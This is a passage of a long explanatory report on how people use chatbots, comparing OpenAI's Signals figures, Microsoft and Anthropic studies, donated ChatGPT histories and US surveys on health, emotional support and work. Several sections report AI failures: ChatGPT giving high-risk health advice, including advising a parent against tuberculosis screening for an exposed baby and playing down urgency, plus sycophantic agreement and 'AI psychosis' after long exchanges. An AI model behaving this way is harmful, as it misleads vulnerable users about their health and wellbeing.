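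If many people are turning to doing, it is most likely happening in the products that Signals leaves out. *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI's separate series on business customers, reports that firms are delegating more work to agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found a similar change in its chatbot, Claude, where the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Anthropic counted only conversations that it could match to job tasks, and Claude is especially popular with programmers, so this rise doesn't contradict the opposite trend on ChatGPT.

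Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, also make message counts harder to interpret. A woman who tells an agent to find a plumber and book the earliest visit types one message. The agent may then read a dozen web pages, write to three firms and put the appointment in her calendar. A count of prompts gives all this the same weight as a question about a song lyric. Agents could therefore take over many household errands while the share of messages classed as "doing" hardly changes. To track that change, companies would have to publish figures on completed tasks or the time agents spend working.

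### What people ask Copilot and Claude

ChatGPT's averages combine phone and computer use. *It's About Time*, Microsoft's 2025 usage report on its Copilot chatbot, separates the two, using 37.5 million conversations from January to September of that year. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour of the day and in every month. On desktop computers, work and technology were the most common topics, and work overtook technology between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Conversations about programming peaked on weekdays and those about games at weekends. Questions about philosophy became more common late at night, and conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day.

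These patterns suggest that people fit chatbots into routines they already had. They also show that a single average can mislead, because a company whose customers mostly use phones will report more health questions than one whose software comes with office computers, even if both companies' customers use each device in the same way.

Microsoft's researchers then studied over 500,000 Copilot conversations about health from January 2026. General information was the largest category, at about 40%. In nearly one in five conversations, people discussed their own symptoms or condition, or those of someone close to them. About one in seven of these personal questions concerned another person, such as a child or a parent. Use again varied by device, with personal concerns concentrated on phones and professional and academic work dominant on desktops.

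Questions about symptoms and emotional health made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night. Some people surely turn to Copilot then because the doctor's office has closed. But students and health workers also stop asking about their work in the evening, which raises the share of personal questions even if no more people feel ill. Separating the two effects would require the number of personal questions at each hour as well as their share. The study included only conversations about health, so it doesn't show how much of Copilot's overall use is about health. Other companies' counts of health questions differ widely.

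In a June 2025 study, Anthropic researchers found that 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", meaning that people sought emotional support or personal advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. The 2.9% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection, because Anthropic counted conversations and included coaching, while OpenAI's economists counted messages under a narrower label. Both shares are small, even though the two services have quite different users.

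### The companies' interests and what others can check

All three companies sell the product they are describing. OpenAI also sells advertising, which it shows only to users of its Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. According to Rijo, about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan and 57.6% of those on Go were unrelated to work in September 2026. A company has reason to stress how often people ask for everyday advice when it wants to attract advertisers, and how often they use it for work when it wants to sell to employers. OpenAI has stressed both everyday advice and work.

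OpenAI also has political aims. It published the first Signals report (OpenAI, 2026) under its global affairs label, partly for governments deciding on matters such as worker training. When the company announced the 2025 paper, it used the findings to argue that access to AI should be "treated as a basic right", which does not follow from a count of messages.

Six of the seven economists who wrote that paper listed an affiliation with OpenAI; Deming was the exception. Chatterji and colleagues had approval from Harvard's ethics board and offer their code on request. Their results were also not especially convenient for OpenAI, which was selling ChatGPT to businesses while they found that programming was a small share of its use and that work's share was shrinking. The numbers therefore deserve more trust than the company's slogans about them.

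Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone can download OpenAI's Signals totals and reuse them for free, as Rijo did. The files include a monthly series for asking, doing and expressing, which readers can use to check the claim about a shift to doing. Researchers can also run the published instructions on conversations that people have agreed to share, and see how much the results depend on the wording of the instructions or on the model that sorts the conversations.

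OpenAI adds a small random number to each count before calculating percentages, so that no one can work out whether a particular message is in the data. The size of this noise depends on how much one message could change all the published tables combined. In the first version of Signals, a message could affect at most one count in each of 21 tables, with a weight of no more than 1.5, so the greatest possible effect was √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.9. Even on cautious assumptions, the noise typically changes a count by a few dozen messages at most, while a monthly sample of 100,000 includes more than 25,000 messages on practical guidance. The noise therefore has little effect on the worldwide percentages. Figures for small countries are less reliable, and OpenAI withholds any count of 100 messages or fewer.

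Outsiders cannot draw a new sample or read the messages behind a label. If the classifier regularly labeled worried questions about a lump as general curiosity about anatomy, outsiders could not detect the error from the totals. OpenAI's own researchers would also have trouble detecting it, since they don't read the messages.

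## What conversations shared with independent researchers show

Outsiders can't read the messages behind OpenAI's totals, but they can ask users to share their conversations, and tens of thousands of people have agreed. These conversations largely confirm OpenAI's account of the main topics, though health makes up a larger share than the company reports. They don't suggest that people are moving from asking to doing.

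### How researchers obtain the conversations

The largest of these collections comes from an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States, who shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year for Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*. It published its first findings in October 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, or about one per adult per week, so the panel probably includes many casual users. Like every collection of this kind, it leaves out people who consider their chats too private to share.

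Other researchers collect chat histories that users donate. ChatGPT lets users download their whole conversation history, and European data-protection law (the GDPR) gives people a right to a copy. Donors pass the file to researchers, usually for a small payment. Donors typed most of the messages before they had heard of the study, so they had no reason to write for an audience. But they can delete embarrassing conversations before downloading the file.

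In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 300 ChatGPT users from the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. They recruited the donors through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. Of the donors, 61% were men. 30% had a ChatGPT Plus subscription, a far larger share than among all ChatGPT users.

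Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, also used Prolific. The 187,000 "histories" in the title are individual conversations, which came from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The donors came from Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs. Two thirds were men, and more than half of the donors in India and Pakistan were 25 or younger. The researchers' companion paper, *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), covers conversations on all subjects. They note there that many of the donors are college students and few have salaried office jobs.

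Public datasets are the easiest to obtain, but they are less like everyday use. WildChat collects conversations through its own website, which uses OpenAI's models, and users know in advance that others will see what they type. According to Karnam and colleagues, a recent version holds 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. Even among its regular users, conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, compared with 6.0 among the donors. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar dataset, also attracted mainly technical users. Other collections contain conversations that people chose to make public. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 of these in November 2025, according to a method note quoted on the web page *chatgpt usage*. People publish a conversation because they want someone to see it, so these collections are a poor guide to how often a subject comes up.

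| Source | People | Conversations | Who is over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | 65,689 | 3.4 million | US adults willing to share |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 | 202,590 | Young men, students, online gig workers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 766 | 187,093 | People who do paid online studies |
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 | 138,231 | Heavy users, men, paying subscribers |
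| WildChat | 2.6 million | 4.7 million | Technical users and one-time visitors |

People also seem to ask less about health on a public site. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) searched about two million conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for people seeking health information. About 37,000, or less than 2%, remained after it excluded conversations that were toxic, academic, fictional or not in English. Even if only half of the original conversations were in English, the share would be below 4%, compared with 10% in the Rutgers panel. Technical users may have other interests, but some people must also be reluctant to share their health problems with strangers.

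Stricter filtering left 11,000 health conversations. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing their situation. Mental health conversations were an exception, because people often explained what was troubling them.

### The subjects in the Rutgers panel

For *State of the Prompt*, a language model read the user's side of each conversation and picked its main subject from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common subject, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and image-making. Users asked a question in four out of five health conversations and wanted ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

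Work ranks below health in the Rutgers data, although OpenAI classes more than a quarter of messages as work. The results differ because OpenAI labels messages by purpose, while the Rutgers researchers label them by subject. For example, a nurse who looks up a drug for a patient is working, but the subject is medicine.

The figures for health are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). That is about half the Rutgers share, and a second Rutgers count that includes emotional support reaches 22%. The Rutgers panel is entirely American, which may explain part of the gap, but the figures clearly also depend heavily on how health is defined.

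Over the year, 49% of the panel's members had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject. These members averaged about eleven conversations a year that were mainly about health, but a few of them may have asked constantly and many only once.

*40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports OpenAI's count that one in four of its regular users sends a health question every week. If a different quarter asked each week, nearly everyone would have asked within a few months. The 49% figure for a whole year therefore suggests that many of the same people ask repeatedly. The panel's lighter use of ChatGPT probably explains some of the difference too.

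Politics is almost as widespread, since 47% of the panel raised it at least once. About 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. In 53% of these, people asked about their own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, while 43% concerned society at large. A question about whether a home office is tax-deductible is therefore more typical than one about the merits of a flat tax. Still, more than 110,000 conversations in this panel alone were about society, so plenty of people do use ChatGPT to think about public questions. People asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations.

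### When people ask, and on whose behalf

Questions about schoolwork rise in late August, dip at Thanksgiving, halve over the winter break and drop again in summer. This pattern supports the suspicion that the small rise in requests for practical guidance in OpenAI's data is partly seasonal.

Work makes up its largest share of conversations at mid-morning, roughly 11%. The share about health is highest at 5 or 6 a.m., when it reaches roughly one in eight, a modest rise from its average of one in ten. Few people are awake then, so the number of health questions may well be higher in the afternoon.

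OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports, under the heading "Closing access gaps", that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. But a clinic that opens from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 64% of the time that a person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake. If people asked about health at a steady rate throughout their waking hours, nearly two thirds of their questions would fall outside clinic hours. The figure is therefore only weak evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because they can't reach a doctor.

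Many health questions are about someone else. In the Rutgers panel, mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. The comparison includes only parents, so the gap isn't due to more women than men in the panel having children. It probably exists because mothers more often look after sick children and now use chatbots as part of that work.

### How well OpenAI's figures hold up

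The donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan are the most direct test of OpenAI's figures, because the companion paper sorts them into OpenAI's own topics. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of the donated conversations, compared with 28.3% in the OpenAI economists' paper, and seeking information made up 22.0%, compared with 21.3%. Writing made up a smaller share of the donated conversations, 21.5% compared with 28.1%.

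Some of this closeness must be luck, since four countries may not be representative of the world. The researchers also used OpenAI's published instructions and one of its models, so a poorly defined category would distort both sets of results in the same way. But a match this close would be unlikely if OpenAI had drawn an unrepresentative sample or misreported its totals.

Personal use also made up most conversations in all four countries (55% to 64%). Work and coursework each accounted for about a fifth. The work share is lower than in OpenAI's data, as expected from a sample with so many students. Karnam and colleagues found that their donors raised a wider range of topics over time, which fits OpenAI's finding that people try more kinds of tasks as they get used to ChatGPT.

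The data give less support to OpenAI's slogan about a move from asking to doing. Across the four countries, asking declined modestly and doing did not grow, while "expressing" rose from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth or more. To see whether the same people had changed, the researchers compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three. Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points, while asking fell by 10.6 and doing by 3.0.

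One of the researchers read 100 "expressing" conversations from each country and found that nearly all contained a request, so they don't show that people increasingly chat for the sake of chatting. One user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India, where they lived. Another listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. The classifier labelled every message and gave the conversation its most common label, so a long explanation could outweigh the question at the end. People may be learning that more background gets them a better answer. Chatbots have also begun to ask more questions, and users' answers are statements rather than requests.

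The companion paper also used a program to group the conversations without preset categories, and found uses that OpenAI's categories do not show. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, with 7.2% of conversations. Current affairs came second in Nigeria with 7.0%, and self-reflection was prominent only in Brazil. Ways to earn money online ranked high in India and Pakistan, as might be expected among people recruited from a site for online jobs.

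### Health questions in four countries

The health study used the same 202,590 conversations, which run from December 2022 to February 2026. It identified 15,555 as being about health, and 60% of the donors had at least one health conversation. The last column of this table shows the share of health conversations with at least one reply that the researchers classed as high-risk.

| Country | Health's share of all conversations | About a dependent (women / men) | High-risk |
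|---|---|---|---|
| India | 7.1% | 3% / 3% | 21.5% |
| Nigeria | 6.7% | 11% / 1% | 20.6% |
| Brazil | 11.6% | 6% / 1% | 22.3% |
| Pakistan | 5.4% | 9% / 4% | 26.3% |

Between 46% and 64% of health conversations were about the user's own health. Women asked on behalf of a dependent, such as a child, far more often than men did, except in India. This agrees with the American finding about mothers, although the researchers could not restrict this comparison to parents.

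General health information was the most common kind of health request in every country, as it was on Microsoft's Copilot. It made up about half of health conversations in Nigeria and around 30% elsewhere. Questions about symptoms, test results and existing conditions made up roughly another third. The share about emotional wellbeing ranged from 1.8% in Nigeria to 17.2% in Brazil.

### How safe the answers were

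The researchers used a language model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to score each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The score reflected how likely the reply was to cause harm, how serious the harm could be and whether the reply included suitable warnings. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and classed 3 or below as high-risk.

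Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6 in all four countries and a most common score of 7. But between 21% and 26% of conversations were high-risk, and more than half of the people who asked about health had at least one. High-risk conversations made up 8% to 12% of those about general information, compared with 33% to 40% of those about symptoms and 40% to 48% of those about existing conditions, where people were most likely to act on the answers.

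These rates are for conversations, and the rate for single replies must be lower. If each reply independently had a hypothetical 5% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with five replies would have a 23% chance of containing at least one high-risk reply (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). Which unit is better depends on whether one bad reply among several good ones is enough to mislead the user.

One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. In 56 of them, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how urgent the problem was. In 61, it gave wrong or harmful advice or left out a necessary warning. It advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. A herbal drink for a simple cough did not count as high-risk. The researcher was not working blind, and no clinicians rated the answers. The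 study measured risk and did not track anyone's health afterwards.

The researchers then repeated the rating for the 5,657 conversations where they could add a profile of the user, which a program had compiled from that person's earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer did. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, because a training plan that suits a healthy adult can injure someone recovering from surgery.

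This second result needs more caution than the first. The instructions let the rating model take a point off for especially vulnerable users, so part of the fall came from the instructions themselves. The model could also add a point for people with strong resources, but few profiles may have qualified. Early versions of ChatGPT could not look up a user's previous conversations, so they can't be faulted for ignoring them. The result is therefore more useful for judging what a chatbot with a good memory should take into account than for judging how careless ChatGPT was.

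The high-risk rate rose with each major version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. The researchers suggest that newer models refuse less and keep conversations going longer. Because each conversation is scored by its worst reply, longer ones are more likely to count as high-risk, so the trend doesn't prove that individual answers got worse. The data include no models released after February 2026.

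### Adviser, assistant or companion

Kissinger and his co-authors feared that people would defer to chatbots, so it is useful to know what role people give them. Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort every exchange in the 300 histories by which of three roles ChatGPT played. ChatGPT is an adviser when the user looks to it for expertise, an assistant when it carries out instructions, and a companion when they talk socially, as equals.

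ChatGPT acted as an adviser in 47.6% of exchanges, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. These shares are close to OpenAI's figures of 49% for asking, 40% for doing and 11% for expressing, although the definitions and the users differ. People most often sought advice about health and finance, and the most common assistant tasks were drafting emails and translating. Assigning the roles is partly a matter of judgement, and GPT-4o's labels matched those of human readers in only 72% of a small test sample.

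The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from about 40% in early 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. A single friendly exchange is enough to count, so the habit is less dominant than these figures suggest. Over roughly the same period, the average donor's share of companion exchanges rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. The share across all donors' exchanges combined was higher, at 14.2%, which suggests that some of the heaviest users account for much of the companion use.

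Role-play made up 43% of companion exchanges and mental health 24%. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce is seeking emotional support, unlike someone who plays a detective in an invented story. ChatGPT was a companion in 35% of voice exchanges, compared with 14% of other exchanges. Speaking aloud seems to encourage companionship, although people who want company may also be the ones who choose to speak.

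Chatbots often end a reply with an offer, such as turning a meal plan into a shopping list. In the study, the share of longer conversations in which donors accepted at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, yet donors turned down or ignored more than half of all suggestions. Accepting a shopping list is also very different from believing a false answer, so this is only slight evidence that users defer to chatbots in the way Kissinger and his co-authors feared.

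### People with symptoms of depression

Averages across all users could hide a group that relies on chatbots for support. Sehgal and colleagues therefore asked their donors to complete the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey of depression symptoms over the previous two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms, though it is not a diagnosis. Of the 766 donors, 195 scored that high.

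| Share of a person's conversations | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Any subject, between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

People with more symptoms raised these troubles about twice as often, but about 94% of their conversations were still about subjects other than mental health. The researchers had a language model label the subjects and did not validate the labels, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. The cause of the difference is also unclear. People who feel low may turn to ChatGPT for support, and those who sleep badly have more time to use it at night. The study can't show whether the conversations helped or harmed people, or replaced talks with friends or a therapist.

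ChatGPT did not seem to treat the group with more symptoms differently from the other group. It directed people to professional help in 16.9% of relevant exchanges with the first group and 16.0% with the second. It was slightly more likely to agree uncritically with the first group, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for topic and other factors.

A program used to identify people with more symptoms from their language alone did little better than chance. Given one person from each group, it would pick the one with more symptoms about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that scanned private conversations for signs of depression in this way would miss many people who were struggling and flag many who were not.

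OpenAI's figure of 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection is lower than most comparable figures from donated histories. Mental health alone made up 5.7% of conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT* and 3.5% in the study by Sehgal and colleagues. The gap is partly because OpenAI counts tips on reducing stress as health advice. Emotional support is a small part of what people ask for even in the studies with higher figures, though a great many people may seek it at some point.

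## What people say they use chatbots for

One in ten American adults say they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington. Surveys rely on self-report, but they can provide figures for a whole country, which company records and donated chat histories can't.

### How many Americans use chatbots, and for what

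Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them every day. The table shows what they use chatbots for.

| Use | Share of all adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 38% | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
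| Making or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

Some news reports presented percentages of all adults as percentages of chatbot users, which makes each use look about half as common among users as it is.

"Searching for information" could mean looking up a train time or reading about the causes of the First World War, so the 86% doesn't show how many people use chatbots for intellectual inquiry. The list also has no entry for recipes, gifts, shopping or schoolwork. The closest entry to cooking is diet and fitness, but someone who only asks how to use up leftover chicken might reasonably answer no to that.

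Pew recruits its panel by writing to random addresses, so nobody can join just because they are keen on technology. In this survey, 87% of invited panel members answered, but the response rate falls to 3% when it includes people who refused to join the panel or dropped out of it. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education and other traits, but the people who take part may still differ from everyone else in ways that weighting can't correct.

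In the survey, 44% of adults said they use ChatGPT, about nine in ten of those who use any chatbot. Gemini was second, with 24%. OpenAI's records therefore cover most American chatbot users, even though they come from a single company.

Young adults use chatbots more than older people for everything on Pew's list. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 27% of adults under 30 use chatbots for medical advice, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over, and 20% use them for emotional support, compared with 2%. But only 23% of the older group use chatbots at all, compared with 66% of the younger group. Among chatbot users, older people are at least as likely to ask for medical advice (about 48%, compared with 41% of younger users) but less likely to seek emotional support (about 9%, compared with 30%).

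Half of American adults don't use chatbots, and two thirds of these non-users told Pew that they were unlikely to use one in the next year. Asked about possible reasons, 60% said lack of interest was a major one, 54% cited concern about their personal information and 45% cited doubts about accuracy. Only 29% said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason.

Use has still grown quickly. In August 2024, 33% of adults told Pew that they had "ever used" a chatbot. In 2026, the question was whether they "ever use" one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might count as a user only under the old wording, so the change may hide some of the growth.

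Pew also asked users how they thought chatbots affected them. Most (58%) said chatbots helped keep them informed, while 10% said chatbots hurt. Opinion was less favorable on creativity, where 43% said chatbots helped and 22% said they hurt, and on relationships with other people, where 72% saw no effect. Many users feel better informed, but it would take a test to find out whether they know or understand more.

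### Health questions and skipped appointments

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults about eight reasons for using chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults used them for at least one of these reasons. The most common was getting information quickly, at 28% of all adults, followed by working out what was causing symptoms, at 25%. The next most common reasons, at 22% each, were low cost, information about treatments and learning more about a doctor's diagnosis. Fewer wanted help with lab results (20%), had questions they were uncomfortable talking about (18%) or were deciding whether to see a doctor (15%).

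Several of these people had evidently seen a doctor already, since they asked about a diagnosis or a lab result. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report similar behavior in a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among recent users of AI for health, 59% did research before seeing a doctor and 56% did so afterwards. Fewer had turned to AI because they could not afford a visit (14%) or could not get access to a provider (16%). Among people in households earning less than $24,000 a year, however, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

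Some people use AI instead of seeing a doctor. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users said that information or advice from AI had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults. But *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a press release from Gallup's survey partner West Health, puts the number of people who had used AI for health at just over 66 million, and 14% of that is about nine million. The percentage is therefore safer to quote than the projection.

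In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked whether people had not seen a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them. It is hard for people to know what they would have done without the chatbot. The answers also don't distinguish people who correctly learned that a cold would pass from those who ignored a dangerous symptom.

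In a survey of 1,343 adults by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 58% of people who had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had asked about mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Many health questions don't need an appointment, so people who didn't follow up had not necessarily skipped one. The Gallup figure of 14%, though flawed, is a better estimate of how often AI replaces a visit.

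Users seem to find the answers helpful more often than they trust them. In the June Pew survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, and 48% found it somewhat helpful. Gallup found recent users evenly divided among trusting AI's health information, distrusting it and doing neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly, and 11% said AI had given them advice they believed unsafe. KFF found much more trust. Among people who had asked about physical health, 69% trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" on the subject. Gallup's neutral option could explain much of this difference. If everyone who chose it had said "a fair amount" instead, Gallup's total would have been about 66%.

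These answers give mixed support to the fear that users will defer to chatbots. People may act on answers they say they distrust, and trust in an answer may be justified. In a later KFF poll, most people who used social media or AI for health information were confident they could tell true information from false, and few checked it with a doctor or another source.

### Personal advice and emotional support

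Pew's category of emotional support or advice leaves out much ordinary help with other people, such as how to answer a rude neighbour. An Elon University survey covers more of it. In May 2026, the university's researchers surveyed 4,268 American adults who use the internet, through the polling firm YouGov. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% had used AI in the previous six months for at least one of seven social, emotional or personal purposes. The center calls them "AI companion users".

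The name is misleading, because one of the seven purposes was to amuse or entertain oneself. Two thirds of the group had used AI for this, and some of them may have done nothing else on the list. Fewer (38%) had asked for advice on personal matters, such as friendships or life choices. They make up about 10% of all adult internet users, so the share who use AI for something more personal than amusement is between 10% and 27%. In the group, 20% had used AI because they felt lonely and 9% for romantic chat.

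More than half of the group (53%), or about 14% of adult internet users, agreed with a statement that they ask AI for help when their dealings with others become difficult. Oddly, only 38% reported asking for any personal advice in the past six months. Some people may not think of difficulties with colleagues or customers as personal. People also tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them, so the 38% is probably closer to actual behavior.

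The survey covers everyday household matters more closely than Pew's does. In the companion group, 67% had sought advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, 48% had asked for practical advice on everyday situations, and 41% had asked about major financial questions, including big purchases. In the same group, 26% had used AI to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. That is at least 7% of adult internet users, and the true share could be higher because the researchers asked only this group the question.

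When asked whom they would rather have a conversation with, 59% of the group chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and most of the rest valued both similarly. AI gave them good advice, according to 71%, and 46% trusted its information and advice completely or a lot. But 35% said that it sometimes agreed with them too much, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Users may not notice this when they most want someone to agree.

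Surveys of young people give fairly similar results even though their questions differ. KFF found that 28% of adults aged 18 to 29 had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a study in JAMA Pediatrics, found that about a fifth of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice. Surveys like this are one of the few ways to learn how teenagers use chatbots, because OpenAI's published data exclude users who say they are under 18.

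People in distress also seek this kind of help more often. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study from Dorit Hadar Shoval, which found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Almost half of users with severe psychological distress had done so. This fits the donated ChatGPT histories, in which people with more symptoms of depression raised mental health about twice as often as others. The shares in Hadar Shoval's study are much larger because a person is counted after a single conversation.

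Pew, Gallup, KFF and Elon surveyed only Americans, while most people who use chatbots live elsewhere. Their percentages don't necessarily apply to countries where doctors are scarcer, or where people mostly go online by phone or get more of their advice from family.

### The ranking that put therapy first

The best-known claim about everyday chatbot use comes from a ranking of 100 uses of generative AI, based on online posts. Marc Zao-Sanders, co-founder of the consultancy and technology company Filtered, published it in Harvard Business Review in 2025. "Therapy/companionship" came first, up from second the year before. Mishra (2025), in *Artificial Intimacy*, notes that "organizing my life" and "finding purpose" entered the list in second and third place, while "generating ideas" fell from first to sixth. Mishra took the ranking as evidence that people were coming to see AI less as a technical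 tool and more as an emotional companion.

Zao-Sanders drew mainly on posts from Reddit forums. He described his method as an expert selection of public discussion, with each use scored from 0 to 10 on how widely people had adopted it and on how much it mattered. Belshaw complained that this was not a methodology. Without rules that someone else could follow, another expert reading the same posts might rank the uses differently.

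A blog post, *Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI* (2025), reproduces the report's entry on therapy with four quotations from users. Only one person, who has a brain injury, clearly describes their own use. They talk to the chatbot every day and get help with family shame, memory and deciding what to eat. Another suggests building an app for lonely people, a third predicts that rejected lovers will talk to imitations of the people who turned them down, and the fourth has read a thread about people using AI to analyse their moods. Four quotations can't represent the whole collection, but these show that comments about a use can easily be mistaken for evidence of it.

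Deming objected that the ranking came from forums, not from what people type into chatbots. He said the claim about therapy was "not true at all" in the ChatGPT data he and his co-authors studied, where relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages.

Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, replied that the two results were closer than they looked. Therapy and companionship made up only about 4% of his data, and ranked first because he had divided the rest among more than a hundred other uses. This largely answers Deming, but it also makes the headline much weaker. At least 20 of the top 100 uses were about writing. If Zao-Sanders had combined them into one category, as OpenAI does, the same posts might well have put writing first.

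The similarity between 4% and 1.9% also means less than the reply implies. The 4% is a share of the uses that Zao-Sanders found in public posts, while the 1.9% is a share of private messages. They could be close by chance, since the number of people who write about a habit has no fixed relation to the number of messages they send.

### Why posts favor striking uses

People rarely post online about asking a chatbot how long to boil an egg. Suppose, as an invented example, that a million people ask for a recipe and one in 100,000 of them posts about it, while 20,000 people use a chatbot as a therapist and one in 1,000 of them posts about it. That would produce ten posts about recipes and twenty about therapy, so a ranking based on posts would place therapy higher even though fifty times as many people had asked for a recipe.

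Zao-Sanders accepts that posts don't measure how common a use is, but argues that they capture how strongly people feel, and that anonymity lets people discuss matters they would otherwise hide. Posts can also describe what happened after the conversation, which a company's message counts leave out. He gives the example of "AI psychosis", in which people lose touch with reality after long exchanges with a chatbot. Few users experienced this, but some of those affected wrote about it on Reddit and similar sites. Posts can therefore give early warning of a rare and serious problem, though they are a poor way to estimate how many people it affects.

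*How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (Zao-Sanders, 2026), a new edition published in June 2026, draws on a much larger collection. Zao-Sanders and Sara Biuk gathered nearly 50,000 records from March 2025 to February 2026, from which people and software together picked out 12,637 uses. According to Harvard Business Review, they also added TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn to their earlier sources.

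Therapy and companionship ranked first again, with more than 1,400 entries. Their share of the collection rose from 5% to 11% in a year, according to *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026*. Part of the rise may be real, but the new sources make it impossible to tell how much. People who make videos about their lives may talk about loneliness more than people who post on technical forums, so adding TikTok could have raised the share even if nobody's habits changed.

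The rest of the ranking shows how much posts can differ from ordinary use. Astrology and tarot readings came 9th and fake reality TV 11th, ahead of medical advice (12th), healthier eating (16th), shopping (27th) and homework (28th). Looking up specific information came 18th, although 86% of chatbot users told Pew that they use chatbots to search for information. People are more likely to post about an unusual use, such as a tarot reading, than a routine one, such as a homework question.

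Zao-Sanders also worries about what he calls "thinkslop", lazy thinking that comes from relying too much on AI. He counts relationship advice, decisions and drafting emails among the uses in which people hand over part of their thinking. One user in the collection wrote, "I was literally outsourcing my brain." Some users, then, notice in themselves something close to what Kissinger and his co-authors feared. But a list of uses can't show how many people stop thinking, because someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may weigh the reply as carefully as they would a friend's opinion.

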